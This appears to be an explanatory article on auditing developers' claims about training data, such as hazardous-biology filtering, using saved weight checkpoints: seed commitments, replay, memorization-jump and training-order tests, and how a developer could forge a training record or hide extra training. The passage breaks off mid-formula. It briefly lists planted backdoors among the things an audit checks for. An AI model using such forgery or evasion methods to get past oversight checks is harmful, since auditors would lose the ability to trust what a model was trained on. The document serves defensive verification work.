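# Verifying claimed training data from sequences of weight checkpoints

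## What a developer claims about training data and what an auditor can examine

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text from many documents, and the developer's choice of documents largely determines what the model knows. Some developers therefore deliberately leave out texts that would, for example, help someone build a biological weapon. To verify training data, an outside auditor must establish whether the developer trained the model on the data it names and on nothing else. One family of methods uses checkpoints, which are copies of the model that the developer saves at intervals during training.

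A typical claim appears in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two models whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. The card says that OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. A companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), adds that OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half. OpenAI's own statements are the only evidence outsiders have for this. *Deep Ignorance*, a post by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, cites the gpt-oss card and notes that some developers report such filtering but none describes its method or how much data it removed.

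Developers have sometimes cited the filtering of training data as a justification for releasing a model's weights at all, according to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). The paper it summarizes, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), calls filtering one of the most common safeguards for open-weight language models. The developers of the biological models Evo 2 and ESM3-open likewise left viral data out. Yet developers publish little that would let anyone check such claims. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) scored 41 model releases against 24 yes-or-no criteria for disclosure about pretraining. The 27 releases that offered open weights but little else met 5.19 criteria on average, and none met the criterion for replicable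 data.

A developer that honestly claims to have filtered hazardous text from its training data has probably still trained on some that slipped through. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the paper behind EleutherAI's post, first checks documents against a list of suspicious terms. Documents with no more than two of those terms, about 92% of the pretraining collection, pass without further review. A classifier, a small model that sorts texts into hazardous and harmless, then judges the rest and makes some mistakes. In a similar experiment, Anthropic found its most accurate classifier too expensive to run over the whole collection and used a smaller, slightly worse one. An auditor who finds a trace of one hazardous text has therefore not necessarily found a lie, but can test the narrower claim that the documents the filter removed stayed out of training. Some reports barely make even that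 claim. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering for sexual content and personal data, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for the future.

### How training works and what a checkpoint holds

Training software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). With natural logarithms, loss is measured in nats, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats and a probability of one quarter gives 1.39. The average loss over a whole text measures how badly the model predicts it, so a text that the model has partly memorized has an unusually low loss.

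In each training step, the software computes the average loss on a batch of text, works out which direction to change each of the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) to lower that loss, and moves them all slightly that way. The learning rate sets how far they move. A run consists of thousands or millions of these steps.

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated one training stage of OLMo 2 1B, a one-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its data and code. The stage covers 50 billion tokens in 23,852 steps. Each step uses 512 chunks of 4,096 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, and the learning rate falls linearly to zero. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, so each segment, the stretch of training between one checkpoint and the next, covers about 2.1 billion tokens. A document of 5,000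 tokens makes up roughly one part in 420,000 of a segment.

Developers train in stages. Pretraining is by far the longest and uses the broadest collection of text. Mid-training continues on a smaller collection chosen for quality or for particular skills. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant through example answers, comparisons between better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's successful attempts at a task. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports the amounts for a later model family from the same institute, also called Olmo 3: up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of mid-training, and 50 or 100 billion more to accustom the model to long documents. OpenAI's claim about gpt-oss covers only pretraining. Such a claim could be literally true even if the developer used the same documents at a later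 stage, so an audit has to cover every stage.

A checkpoint holds at least the weights. A full one also holds the optimizer's state, the running statistics of recent weight adjustments that the software uses to compute the next one. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, write a single step as

(θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁) = f(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ)

where θ stands for the weights, s for the optimizer's state, d for the batch and f for the update procedure. Anyone who wants to repeat step i needs all three inputs. Developers save full checkpoints anyway, because they need them to continue a run: in *ArchSpace* (2026), a study of model designs, each later stage of training begins by restoring both weights and optimizer state. *SwaFlow* (2026), an open release of a family of language models, includes 386 full states along with the data order, and an outsider can resume training from any of them. The public gpt-oss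 download contains only the finished weights.

### Three ways a record can be false

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term Proof-of-Training-Data for a procedure by which a developer convinces an auditor that particular data produced a given set of weights. The developer gives the auditor a training record, which contains the data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and the series of checkpoints.

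A developer can falsify the data in such a record by hidden addition, which means training on documents that the record omits. It can add them to the declared batches or train on them in separate batches between the declared ones. It can also skip data, listing documents that it never used. In a substitution, it does both, skipping some declared text and training on undeclared text in its place.

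A false claim of filtering always involves hidden addition, because the model was trained on documents that the developer claims to have excluded and the record omits them. (If the record listed them, a text search would find them.) A careful cheater would prefer substitution, because extra training tends to move the weights further than the declared data would, and skipping a matching amount of declared text keeps the total movement about normal. Skipping data cannot by itself make a filtering claim false, but it matters when a developer overstates how much it trained, for instance to suggest that it did safety training that it skipped.

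### Six things an auditor might want to know

Choi and colleagues list six goals for an audit, each with its own motive for lying and its own standard of success.

| What the auditor wants to establish | Why a developer might lie | What a test has to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| No data of a disallowed kind | To hide an ability that would attract scrutiny | A sizeable extra portion of data from a different source |
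| No more data than stated | To stay under a reporting threshold | Training on some multiple of the declared amount |
| At least the stated data | To save computing costs or avoid required data | Training on only a fraction of the declared amount |
| No borrowed starting weights | To hide earlier training or copy another developer's work | A run that began from an already trained model |
| No backdoor (a rare input that triggers forbidden behaviour) | To keep hidden access to the model | Code or data that plants one |
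| No use of one particular document | To conceal copyrighted or uncurated material | That document anywhere in training |

No single test works for all six. To check that the developer used at least the stated data, an auditor can draw declared documents at random and see whether the model predicts them unusually well. This sampling can't rule out undeclared data because, as Liu and Sharma point out, a model can show every sign of having learned the declared data and still have learned other data too. Borrowed weights require a different test, since a record may be accurate about each of its own steps and false only about what came before them. The remedy is to dictate how the run must start, which requires commitments before training begins.

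A claim of filtering falls under the goal of no disallowed data if the developer secretly used hazardous documents in bulk. If it used only a handful, the claim is closer to the last row of the table and much harder to check. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that an audit that uses far less compute than the original training will almost certainly miss a record that is false about only a few documents, so they aim to catch records that are false about a substantial share.

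An auditor checking a filtering claim has an advantage over one looking for hidden data in general, because there are specific texts to check. If the developer hands over the documents its filter removed, the auditor can test the model on them. The test is only as complete as that set of documents, and a developer determined to cheat could train on hazardous text from elsewhere.

### What the auditor sees and does

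A checkpoint audit consists mostly of three checks. In the memorization check, the auditor measures whether the model gets better at predicting each segment's declared text by the next checkpoint. In the distance check, the auditor compares how far the weights moved in each segment and looks for suspiciously large moves. In a replay, the auditor reruns a segment from its starting checkpoint and compares the resulting weights with the reported ones.

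Memorization tests take much less computation than replay. Choi and colleagues estimate that their tests, run on 1% of the data in each segment, together with the checks on the data order, add 1.3% to the computation used for training. Replaying any part of the training takes as much computation as that part did originally, so an auditor who replayed all of it would need as much as the developer used.

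Outsiders almost never have the access that these checks require. A user who reaches a model through a company's online service sees only its answers. If the weights are open, the user can also examine the finished model. Choi and colleagues assume an auditor who receives the whole training record, keeps it secret, and has hardware that can reproduce parts of the run, though not necessarily to the last digit. For cases where the developer and auditor don't trust each other enough for that, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes sending the record to a data center that both trust and repeating parts of the training there. Even with full access, the protocol of Choi and colleagues doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because it requires the developer to fix the data in advance, which is impossible when the model's own attempts become the training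 data.

The protocol also assumes that a cheating developer is a "covert adversary", one that would gain from breaking the rule but breaks it only if it can still appear compliant. Shavit (2023) borrows this idea from cryptography in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*. Shavit has in mind companies answering to a regulator that can fine or prosecute them, and governments that inspect one another, as the United States and Russia did under their missile treaties. An audit does not have to be certain to succeed, because a good chance of exposure may be enough to deter a covert adversary. But one that knows audits miss small additions will keep its additions small. Choi and colleagues allow the adversary any feasible amount of computation, including more than the original training took.

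### How to read a detection result

Statistical checks make two kinds of error, and the evidence on checkpoint audits is hard to judge without measures of both. Suppose an auditor has eight documents, four of which the developer trained on. The auditor gives each a memorization score, which is the average loss on comparable unseen text minus the loss on the document. The four documents used in training score 0.09, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01 nats per token, and the other four score 0.06, 0.02, 0.00 and −0.01.

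If the auditor flags everything above 0.04, it catches two of the four used documents, a detection rate of 50%. It also flags one of the four unused documents, a false-positive rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.07 removes the false positive but lowers the detection rate to 25%. A third measure, the AUC (area under the curve), doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen used document scores higher than a randomly chosen unused one. The used document scores higher in 12 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect test would give 1.

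A test can have a respectable AUC and still be nearly useless as grounds for accusing a developer. Banaei and colleagues inserted documents once each into the OLMo 2 stage described above and compared the resulting model with a nearly identical one that was not trained on them, a better comparison than any real auditor would have. The test's AUC was 0.767, but at a false-positive rate of 1% it caught 3.8% of the inserted documents. If a filter removed a million documents and the developer secretly trained on a thousand of them, a test with those error rates would flag about 38 of the thousand, along with about 9,990 documents that the developer never used.

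Few auditors of a filtering claim need to judge each document individually. Banaei and colleagues distinguish between whether the developer used a given document and whether it used a given collection. The second question is easier to answer because the auditor can average the scores of many documents, which cancels out much of the noise.

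## Why a false training record can be built and how commitments made before training limit it

The developer supplies the training record, including the checkpoint files. A developer that trained on hazardous documents could try to fabricate a record that lists only harmless data but ends in the same final weights. The crudest attempt, which takes almost no work, is to present the final weights as the random starting point and claim that no training took place. Rules that the developer must follow from the start of the run can block that attempt and make subtler ones much harder.

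### From proving ownership to proving data

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) addresses disputes over stolen models, in which two parties claim the same model and the real owner has to show that it did the work of training. The owner hands over its checkpoints and a list of the data in each batch. An arbitrator replays some of the training segments and accepts the claim if the results are close enough to the recorded weights. A thief may have the final weights and even the full dataset, but it lacks the starting weights, the batch order and the other random choices of the original run. It would have to invent a path to the final weights, and Jia and colleagues argue that working backwards from them takes at least as much computation as training forwards. That is enough for ownership disputes, because a thief would save no computation by faking the record. However, Shavit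 reports that later papers describe false records that pass the original checks.

An audit of training data faces a stronger opponent because the developer ran the training itself, so it already has the true record and only needs to alter it. It may also be willing to spend heavily. Shavit imagines a developer that would spend twice the cost of a training run to hide a breach of the rules. He named this harder problem Proof-of-Training-Transcript, and his definition rates a protocol by how long the audit takes and how long the fastest successful forgery would take. Choi and colleagues define Proof-of-Training-Data, which doesn't require checking the training settings but does require a protocol to withstand any computationally feasible cheat.

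Shavit points out that the auditor has an advantage because the developer must commit to its record before it knows which tests the auditor will run. The auditor can therefore keep some tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity.

### What a valid proof has to achieve

Call the true data D\*, the true settings M\*, the final weights W\* and the supporting evidence J\*, which in practice is the series of checkpoints. The audit V returns 1 to accept a record and 0 to reject it. Choi and colleagues require, first, that an honest developer usually passes:

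Pr[V(D\*, M\*, J\*, W\*) = 1] ≥ 1 − δ₁

They also require that for every feasible method of producing a false record (D, M, J) with D ≠ D\*, the audit usually rejects the result:

Pr[V(D, M, J, W\*) = 0] ≥ 1 − δ₂

The probabilities account for hardware noise and random choices by both sides. δ₁ limits how often the audit rejects an honest developer, δ₂ limits how often it accepts a dishonest one, and both must be far below one half. With δ₁ = 0.01 and δ₂ = 0.1, the audit would on average reject at most 1% of honest records and accept at most 10% of false ones. These rates apply to whole records, unlike the false-positive rate of a memorization test, which applies to individual texts.

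Choi and colleagues do not claim to meet this definition. Read literally, D ≠ D\* covers even a record that omits a single document, and they expect to miss omissions that small. Shavit's version avoids this problem by counting a record as false only when its data or settings differ from the truth by more than a set amount. Choi and colleagues offer heuristic tests aimed at two conditions.

Verification depends on two properties, uniqueness and faithfulness. Uniqueness means that the developer can't find a second dataset that, if actually trained on under the agreed rules, would lead through valid checkpoints to the same final weights. Faithfulness means that the auditor catches checkpoints that did not come from training on the declared data. The auditor can settle doubts about faithfulness by replaying the training, though this takes extra compute. Replay can't help if uniqueness fails,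 because every step of the false record would be correct and repeating the entire run would confirm it. Uniqueness therefore depends on restricting in advance which runs count as valid.

### How the seed ties a run to its data

A developer that can choose its own starting weights can pick ones suspiciously close to the final weights it wants. If it can also choose or reorder data while looking at the current weights, it can steer training toward that result. Choi and colleagues prevent both with a cryptographic hash, a function that turns any file into a short number. Even the smallest change to the file produces an unrelated number, and no known method of finding a file that matches a given number is better than trial and error.

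1. Before training, the developer hashes every document.
2. It joins these hashes together, adds a 32-bit number of its own choosing, and hashes the result to get a seed.
3. It feeds the seed into two public random-number generators. One produces the starting weights and the other shuffles the documents into their training order.
4. It sets aside the last documents in that order and never trains on them, so the auditor has unseen text for comparison that the developer did not pick.

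With H for the hash, d₁ to dₐ for the documents, ∘ for joining and r for the chosen number, the seed is

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Nobody has to receive anything at this stage, because the auditor can later recompute the seed from the documents, or from their hashes alone, and check that it produces the reported starting weights and data order.

In a toy example, suppose six documents, A to F, have the hashes 17, 42, 8, 93, 55 and 71, and the developer chooses 30 as its extra number. A running total starts at 0. For each hash in turn, and then for the extra number, the developer adds the number to the total, squares the sum, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997 as the new total. The totals are 289, 888, 231, 291, 76, 672 and finally 286, which is the seed. The six documents have 720 possible orders, and if we number them alphabetically from 0, order 286 is C B F E A D.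 If the developer then edits one word of document C and its hash becomes 77, the totals become 289, 888, 27, 442, 750, 69 and 828. Because 828 is past the last order, we subtract 720 to get order 108, which is A F D B C E. Every document has moved, the held-out document at the end is E instead of D, and the starting weights have changed too because they come from the same seed.

The 32-bit number lets a developer run several experiments on one dataset, and it allows about 4.3 billion seeds. A dishonest developer could get billions more by making a trivial edit to the dataset, such as moving a comma. The extra seeds help little, because each one gives initial weights and a data order unrelated to the last. The developer also has to choose the documents before knowing which weights they will update, which makes the documents hard to tailor. Choi and colleagues concede that documents built to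 push almost any model in a chosen direction would get around this, but they knew of no way to make them.

A matching seed shows that the declared order follows from the declared data, but the auditor must still check that the run followed that order. Choi and colleagues check this statistically by sampling documents from a segment and counting how many have a memorization jump above the median for the training data as a whole. If the model had not trained on those documents in that segment, about half should be above the median. A count of 65 or more out of 100 would occur by chance less than 0.2% of the time.

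### Why a lucky starting point is unlikely

A dishonest developer could repeatedly train on a clean dataset, changing the random seed each time, until one run happened to end at the weights they already have. Choi and colleagues argue informally that the number of attempts needed would grow faster than any fixed power of the model's size.

Their argument rests on a symmetry of neural networks. The units inside a hidden layer have no natural order. Swap two of them, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, and the network computes the same function with its weights in different places. In symbols,

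M₁Fᵀσ(FM₂x) = M₁σ(M₂x)

where M₂ and M₁ are the weights before and after the layer, σ is the function that each unit applies, and F is any reordering. A layer of 4 units has 24 arrangements and a layer of 10 has about 3.6 million. Ordinary training treats them all alike: rearrange the starting weights, train on the same data, and the final weights come out rearranged in the same way. The usual random starting weights are also equally likely to come in any arrangement, so the final weights are too.

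Suppose the cheat needs to land within distance r of its target, and the rearranged copies of any final set of weights lie more than 2r apart. At most one copy can then be close enough, because two points within r of the target are at most 2r apart. With 10 hidden units, the chance of a hit is at most one in 3.6 million per attempt. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of units, which makes the search infeasible.

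The argument's weak point is its assumption that the rearranged copies of the final weights lie far apart, and Choi and colleagues give two cases that break it. A model with a single linear layer that can fit its data has one best solution, and training gets close to it from any start, so a cheat needs no luck to reach it. A two-layer network trained to output zero for every input ends with all its weights at zero, so rearranging them changes nothing and all the copies coincide. Large language models resemble neither case, and experiments on large networks do find many separate end points, but nobody has worked out which conditions would turn this sketch of an argument into a proof. An auditor can at least rearrange a particular model's final weights and measure how far the copies lie from the original.

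### Whether different data can give the same weights

Someone falsifying a training record might not need a new run. They could keep the true checkpoints and change only the list of data, replacing each batch that contained hazardous text with a harmless one that would have moved the weights almost identically. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021), which examines companies' claims to have removed someone's data from a model, calls this forgeability. One dataset forges another, within a tolerance ε, if for every recorded step it contains a batch whose update lands within ε of the recorded next checkpoint.

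Thudi and colleagues proved that large batches make it possible to forge a training record. An update averages over the examples in a batch, and averages over large batches from the same source differ little. If σ² is the variance of the updates from single examples and b is the batch size, the chance that a batch's update lies ε or more from the mean update is at most σ²/(bε²). This limit shrinks as batches grow, so with large enough batches, one dataset can be passed off as another from the same source at any error tolerance above zero. In a small test on handwritten digits, with batches of 1,000 images, the researchers got within about 10⁻⁶ of the recorded weights. They concluded that a series of checkpoints alone can't prove that a particular data point wasn't used in training.

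Baluta and colleagues (2023), in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion by allowing no tolerance. They give conditions under which no other set of examples could have produced exactly the same update, and these conditions are quick to check on an actual checkpoint. Every checkpoint they sampled met them, including ones that the earlier method had counted as forgeable. They also found that small errors grow during training into clear differences between the final models.

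An auditor's hardware determines whether they can insist on exact agreement. Computers round off when they add numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and graphics chips often vary the order. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, got exact agreement when they repeated steps on the same type of chip with this variation switched off. On a different type of chip, repeating the steps honestly gave results that differed by about 10⁻⁶. An auditor with different hardware therefore has to allow some tolerance, and a forgery could pass if its errors fell within it.

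Suliman and colleagues then measured whether existing forgeries had errors small enough to pass as honest error. When a forgery replaced every example in a batch, it missed the recorded weights by at least 10,000 times the largest honest error in two of the number formats they tried. In bfloat16, a less precise format, it missed by about 100 times the largest honest error. Both gaps are large enough to expose the forgery. But when the forgery replaced one example in a batch of 100 and the training used bfloat16, the miss was sometimes no larger than the honest error. This is a problem for verifying that hazardous documents were filtered out, since a few such documents scattered through large batches look much more like this case. The experiments used networks of at most 5.7 million weights, so the gap in a large language model is unknown.

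An exact forgery would leave no error to detect. For simple, fully connected networks, Suliman and colleagues prove that two different single examples never give the same update, but that different batches can, in infinitely many ways, if the inputs may be any real numbers. They conjecture that finding such a batch made of valid images is computationally infeasible. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) support this in *The Measure of Deception* by showing that, under mild assumptions, the set of data points that would imitate a given update within ε shrinks at a rate of ε to the power (d − r)/2, where d is the number of dimensions of the data and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d − r were 20, reducing ε tenfold would shrink the limit on the set's size by a factor of ten billion. Random data will almost never forge an update, so a forger has to use unusual data, which an auditor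 might notice. However, rare points are not necessarily hard to find deliberately, and the result measures volumes in a continuous space, whereas text is made of discrete tokens.

Committing to the data before training avoids much of this dispute. Thudi and colleagues placed no restriction on the order of the data, whereas the seed rule fixes both the order and the starting weights. Swapping even one document changes the seed, so the order and starting weights in the forged record no longer match its data. The forger would have to find a swap that produces the same seed, which a good hash prevents.

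### What a commitment leaves open

These commitments don't stop a developer from using more data than it committed to. It can hash a clean dataset, derive the seed, start from the prescribed weights and follow the prescribed order, but insert batches of hazardous documents between the committed ones, and every hash will still match. Choi and colleagues leave this problem, hidden addition, to other tests.

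More detailed bookkeeping does not fix the problem by itself. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes a ledger with an entry for each step or checkpoint, listing the documents used and a commitment to the resulting weights. Each entry's hash depends on all the earlier ones, so nobody can change an old entry unnoticed. The paper states that this protects the record but does not verify that the developer carried out the training correctly. If the developer writes a false entry at the time, the ledger preserves it like any other.

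Liu and Sharma combine such a chain with replay. Their software fingerprints the weights and the optimizer's state before and after every step, and each step has to begin where the previous one ended, which leaves no gap for unrecorded steps. A recorded step could still include hidden documents, so the software also repeats random steps and compares the results. If it repeats 1% of them, a developer that falsified 300 steps has about a 5% chance of escaping these repeats, but one that falsified a single step has a 99% chance. For a model of two billion parameters, the system made training take at most 1.19 times as long. The fast version assumes that the developer cannot tamper with a disguised program running on the developer's own machines.

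The seed is also limited because the developer needs all the documents before the first step. As a partial remedy, Choi and colleagues propose that the developer make a new seed from each batch of data as it arrives, and use it to set the order in which training continues. This would suit a developer that chooses its mid-training data only after seeing how pretraining went. Each batch must be large enough that nobody can search through all its possible orders. Six documents can be ordered in only 720 ways, while twenty can be ordered in more than two quintillion.

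The same need for data in advance keeps reinforcement learning outside the protocol, and Shavit left that problem open too. A developer could perhaps hash each round of the model's attempts before training on them. This would prevent it from changing the declared attempts later, but the auditor would still need evidence that the model produced all of them, rather than the developer writing some from the documents it claims to have excluded.

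## What saved checkpoints reveal about when a text was trained on

A language model usually predicts a text a little better just after training on it than before, and part of that gain fades as training continues. Some developers publish their checkpoints and the order of their training data, so researchers can follow this rise and fall for any text in the run. These runs involve no deception, so they show what an auditor should expect to find when a training record is true.

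### The memorization score and the memorization jump

A text may have a low loss only because it is easy to predict, and its loss may fall during a segment only because the model is improving at everything. Choi and colleagues correct for this with two subtractions. For a text d and a checkpoint with weights W, the memorization score is

M(d, W) = average loss of W on unseen texts − loss of W on d

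and the memorization jump over segment i is

ΔM(d, i) = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

Suppose a developer used a text once, between checkpoints 1 and 2. With invented losses, in nats per token, the calculation looks like this:

| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss on unseen texts | 3.05 | 3.00 | 2.96 |
| Loss on the text | 3.10 | 2.92 | 2.93 |
| Memorization score | −0.05 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
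| Memorization jump | | 0.13 | −0.05 |

The loss on the text falls by 0.18 in the segment that contains it. General improvement accounts for 0.05 of that, and the jump is the remaining 0.13. By checkpoint 3 the model has improved on unseen texts but not on this one, so the score drops. The score at checkpoint 1 is negative because the text is harder than average. That extra difficulty affects the scores both before and after the segment, so it largely cancels out of the jump. The correction for general improvement is imperfect because if a segment contains a lot of chemistry, the model will improve by more than the average on every chemistry text, including those it never trained on.

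### Where memorization peaks

Choi and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divided the data into 18 segments of about 490 million tokens each. They drew a heat map with a row for each segment's data and a column for each checkpoint, colouring each cell by the average memorization score. In every row the highest score fell at the checkpoint saved right after that segment, so the peaks formed a diagonal line. Scores then declined gradually over the later checkpoints. When the researchers grouped the texts by a different random order, the diagonal disappeared.

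Most individual texts had an above-median jump in their own segment, though the majority was slim in the first segment. This suggests that the averages were not produced by a few heavily memorized texts alone. Even so, the jumps of texts the model had just trained on overlapped with those of unseen texts.

The researchers found the same diagonal in Pythia, a family of models that EleutherAI released with many checkpoints and the exact data order. They examined versions with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, and the pattern was clearer in the larger ones. The diagonal also appeared in both passes of a GPT-2 run that went through the same texts twice, in a new random order each time.

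An auditor can score only a sample of the text. The GPT-2 maps used all of it and the main Pythia maps used 10%, but the pattern was still visible with 1% and sometimes with 0.1%, which for GPT-2 is about half a million tokens per segment. Small samples worked best on the largest model and worst on the smallest one late in training. Over the last 18 checkpoints of the 70-million-parameter Pythia, the jumps were almost the same for a segment's own texts as for unseen texts, and in small samples the peak often fell at the wrong checkpoint. The 1-billion-parameter model still showed a clear diagonal at the end of training.

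Choi and colleagues link the late weakening to the learning rate, which shrinks towards the end of a run, so each text changes the weights less. The weakening is a problem for auditors because developers may introduce specially chosen data at that point. For instance, the learning rate falls to zero in the OLMo 2 mid-training stage described earlier.

### Turning the diagonal into a probability

The data-order check described earlier, in which the auditor counts the texts in a segment whose jumps are above the median for the run, puts a number on this pattern. If t of n sampled texts are above the median, the probability that a random selection from the run would do at least as well is

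p = P(X ≥ t), where X follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability ½

Suppose 55% of the texts are above the median. With 100 texts, a count of 55 or more would happen by chance 18% of the time, but with 1,000 texts, a count of 550 or more would happen by chance less than 0.1% of the time. A larger sample can therefore make the auditor confident that an effect exists, even if it is small for each text. Auditors can also pool the counts from all the segments, so they need few texts from each.

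The median must come from texts used elsewhere in the run, because a false order would still consist of texts that the developer used. (To look for skipped data, Choi and colleagues compare with unseen text instead.) The test can show which segment a text was used in but not where in that segment, so the developer must save a checkpoint at least twice per pass over the data. A low p also doesn't show that every declared text was used. If the developer had used only 80% of a segment, that 80% would usually produce enough high jumps to pass.

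### Training order in the finished model

Some trace of the order remains even when the auditor has only the final model. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, wanted to establish whether somebody had built a model on top of another developer's open one. They took texts from the original training run, measured how probable the suspect model found each one, and correlated those probabilities with the texts' positions in the run. If the suspect model descends from that run, later texts should tend to be slightly more probable. In symbols, their statistic is

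φ = ρ(log μ(xᵢ) − log μ₀(xᵢ), tᵢ)

where μ(xᵢ) is the probability that the suspect model gives text xᵢ, tᵢ is the text's position in training, and ρ is Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings. μ₀ is a reference model from an unrelated run. Subtracting its result removes much of the variation in how hard the texts are, and this reduced the amount of text needed about tenfold.

The correlations were tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but the researchers could test up to a million texts. A correlation of 0.01 among 10,000 texts would arise by chance about 16% of the time. Among a million texts, that probability falls below 10⁻²³. The researchers tested more than 40 models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, that other people had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo. They obtained p-values of 10⁻⁸ or less for all but six.

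These p-values are exact because the original developer shuffled the data. The shuffle did not depend on the probabilities that an unrelated model assigns to the texts, so the true order is no more likely to match that model's ranking than any other order. Five texts have 120 possible orders, so the chance of a perfect match is 1 in 120, whatever the texts contain. For larger collections, one can compare the true order's correlation with those from 999 random reorderings. For an unrelated model, the true order would give the highest correlation once in a thousand times. Tests that compare texts used in training with unused texts have no such guarantee, because the two groups may differ in date or subject.

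The guarantee fails if the developer deliberately arranged the texts, for example by putting the easiest ones last. An auditor can rule this out by requiring the order to be generated from a seed computed from the data. If training has several stages, the test works on the order within each shuffled stage.

Kuditipudi and colleagues also found an apparent error in a published training record. EleutherAI lists one Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters as trained on a version of the dataset without duplicates. The model's probabilities showed no correlation with the order of the data in that version (p = 0.91) but did correlate with the order in the version with duplicates (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰). Somebody most likely mislabeled the file.

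The order in which a model saw its training data can remain detectable after much more training. The order of OLMo's first pass over its data was still detectable after another 544 billion tokens, with p < 10⁻¹⁰. For a later version, OLMo 1.7, the test still worked after another 2.3 trillion tokens, but it needed four times as much text and reached only p < 10⁻⁴. A developer that wants to keep most of its data private could disclose the order of one part, such as its Wikipedia articles, and let outsiders test that part.

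This durability limits what the test can show about filtering. Every fine-tuned model in the experiment had trained on additional data, and nearly all still matched the original order. A developer that secretly continued training on hazardous documents would probably pass too. Liu and Sharma therefore count training-order methods among those that usually can't rule out undeclared data.

### Recency in a model's internal activations

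The methods described so far use only the probabilities a model assigns to text. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, looked instead at a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They took facts about 16,000 famous people, replaced each name with an invented alias, and divided the people into six groups. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, on one group after another, with five passes over each.

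Afterwards they gave the model a new question about each alias and recorded its activations. The six groups' average activations, plotted in two suitably chosen dimensions, lay along a straight line in the order of training. The researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers that take activations as input, on 80% of the aliases and tested them on the rest. The probes distinguished aliases in the first group from those in the last with over 90% accuracy, but were less accurate on neighbouring groups. Differences in the size of the activations or in the model's confidence explained only part of the probes' ability to tell groups apart.

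A group's position on the line is an imperfect indicator of when the model was trained on it. Retraining on an old group moved it to the recent end, and training on a group for 15 passes instead of five also moved it in that direction. After 30 more passes over all six groups mixed together, the probes' accuracy on the first and last groups fell to about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The results were weaker for individual training examples. In a separate experiment, every person appeared in both of two stages, but with different questions in each. Probes identified which stage contained a particular question only about 60% of the time, and mixed training removed even this signal. This figure is more relevant to filtering claims, which concern particular documents. An auditor would also need examples with known dates to train the probes, and nobody has shown that the method works on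 the order of pretraining data.

### How traces fade and return

In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) say that a training procedure has forgotten an example if, k steps after last using it, a given test can detect it with no more than a given success rate. Whether an example counts as forgotten therefore depends on the test. They compared models trained with and without certain extra examples and found forgetting in image, speech and language models. Repeated examples and unusual examples were forgotten more slowly. So were examples used just before a tenfold cut in the learning rate, because the smaller updates that followed did less to overwrite them.

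In the simple case of estimating an average from randomly drawn data, a bound on how well anyone can detect an early example provably shrinks in proportion to 1/k. The example becomes harder to detect because the observer doesn't know what training followed it. Someone who knows all the other data and the exact batch order, such as an auditor with a true and complete training record, can repeat the training with and without the example and see which result matches the actual model. On a small image classifier, this method identified early examples with 97% accuracy long after ordinary tests could no longer detect them.

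Recent studies suggest that the traces a text leaves don't always fade with time. In the *Hubble* (2025) models, traces of texts that researchers inserted into the training data peaked and then decayed. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a Swiss family of open models, describes a possible opposite effect, in which book passages introduced during the first 9 trillion tokens seemed to leave stronger traces than passages introduced over the next 3 trillion. The developers had trained Apertus with a method that discourages word-for-word memorization, which may have changed the usual pattern. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that small models needed fewer repetitions to memorize a sequence later in training. An auditor therefore can't use a jump measured early in a run as the standard for a later segment.

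Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, investigated why some texts last. At a given training step, each text in the batch contributes a small update to the weights. They write the effect of training text z on the loss of text x as

I = −‖Φ(x)‖ · ‖u(z)‖ · cos(Φ(x), u(z))

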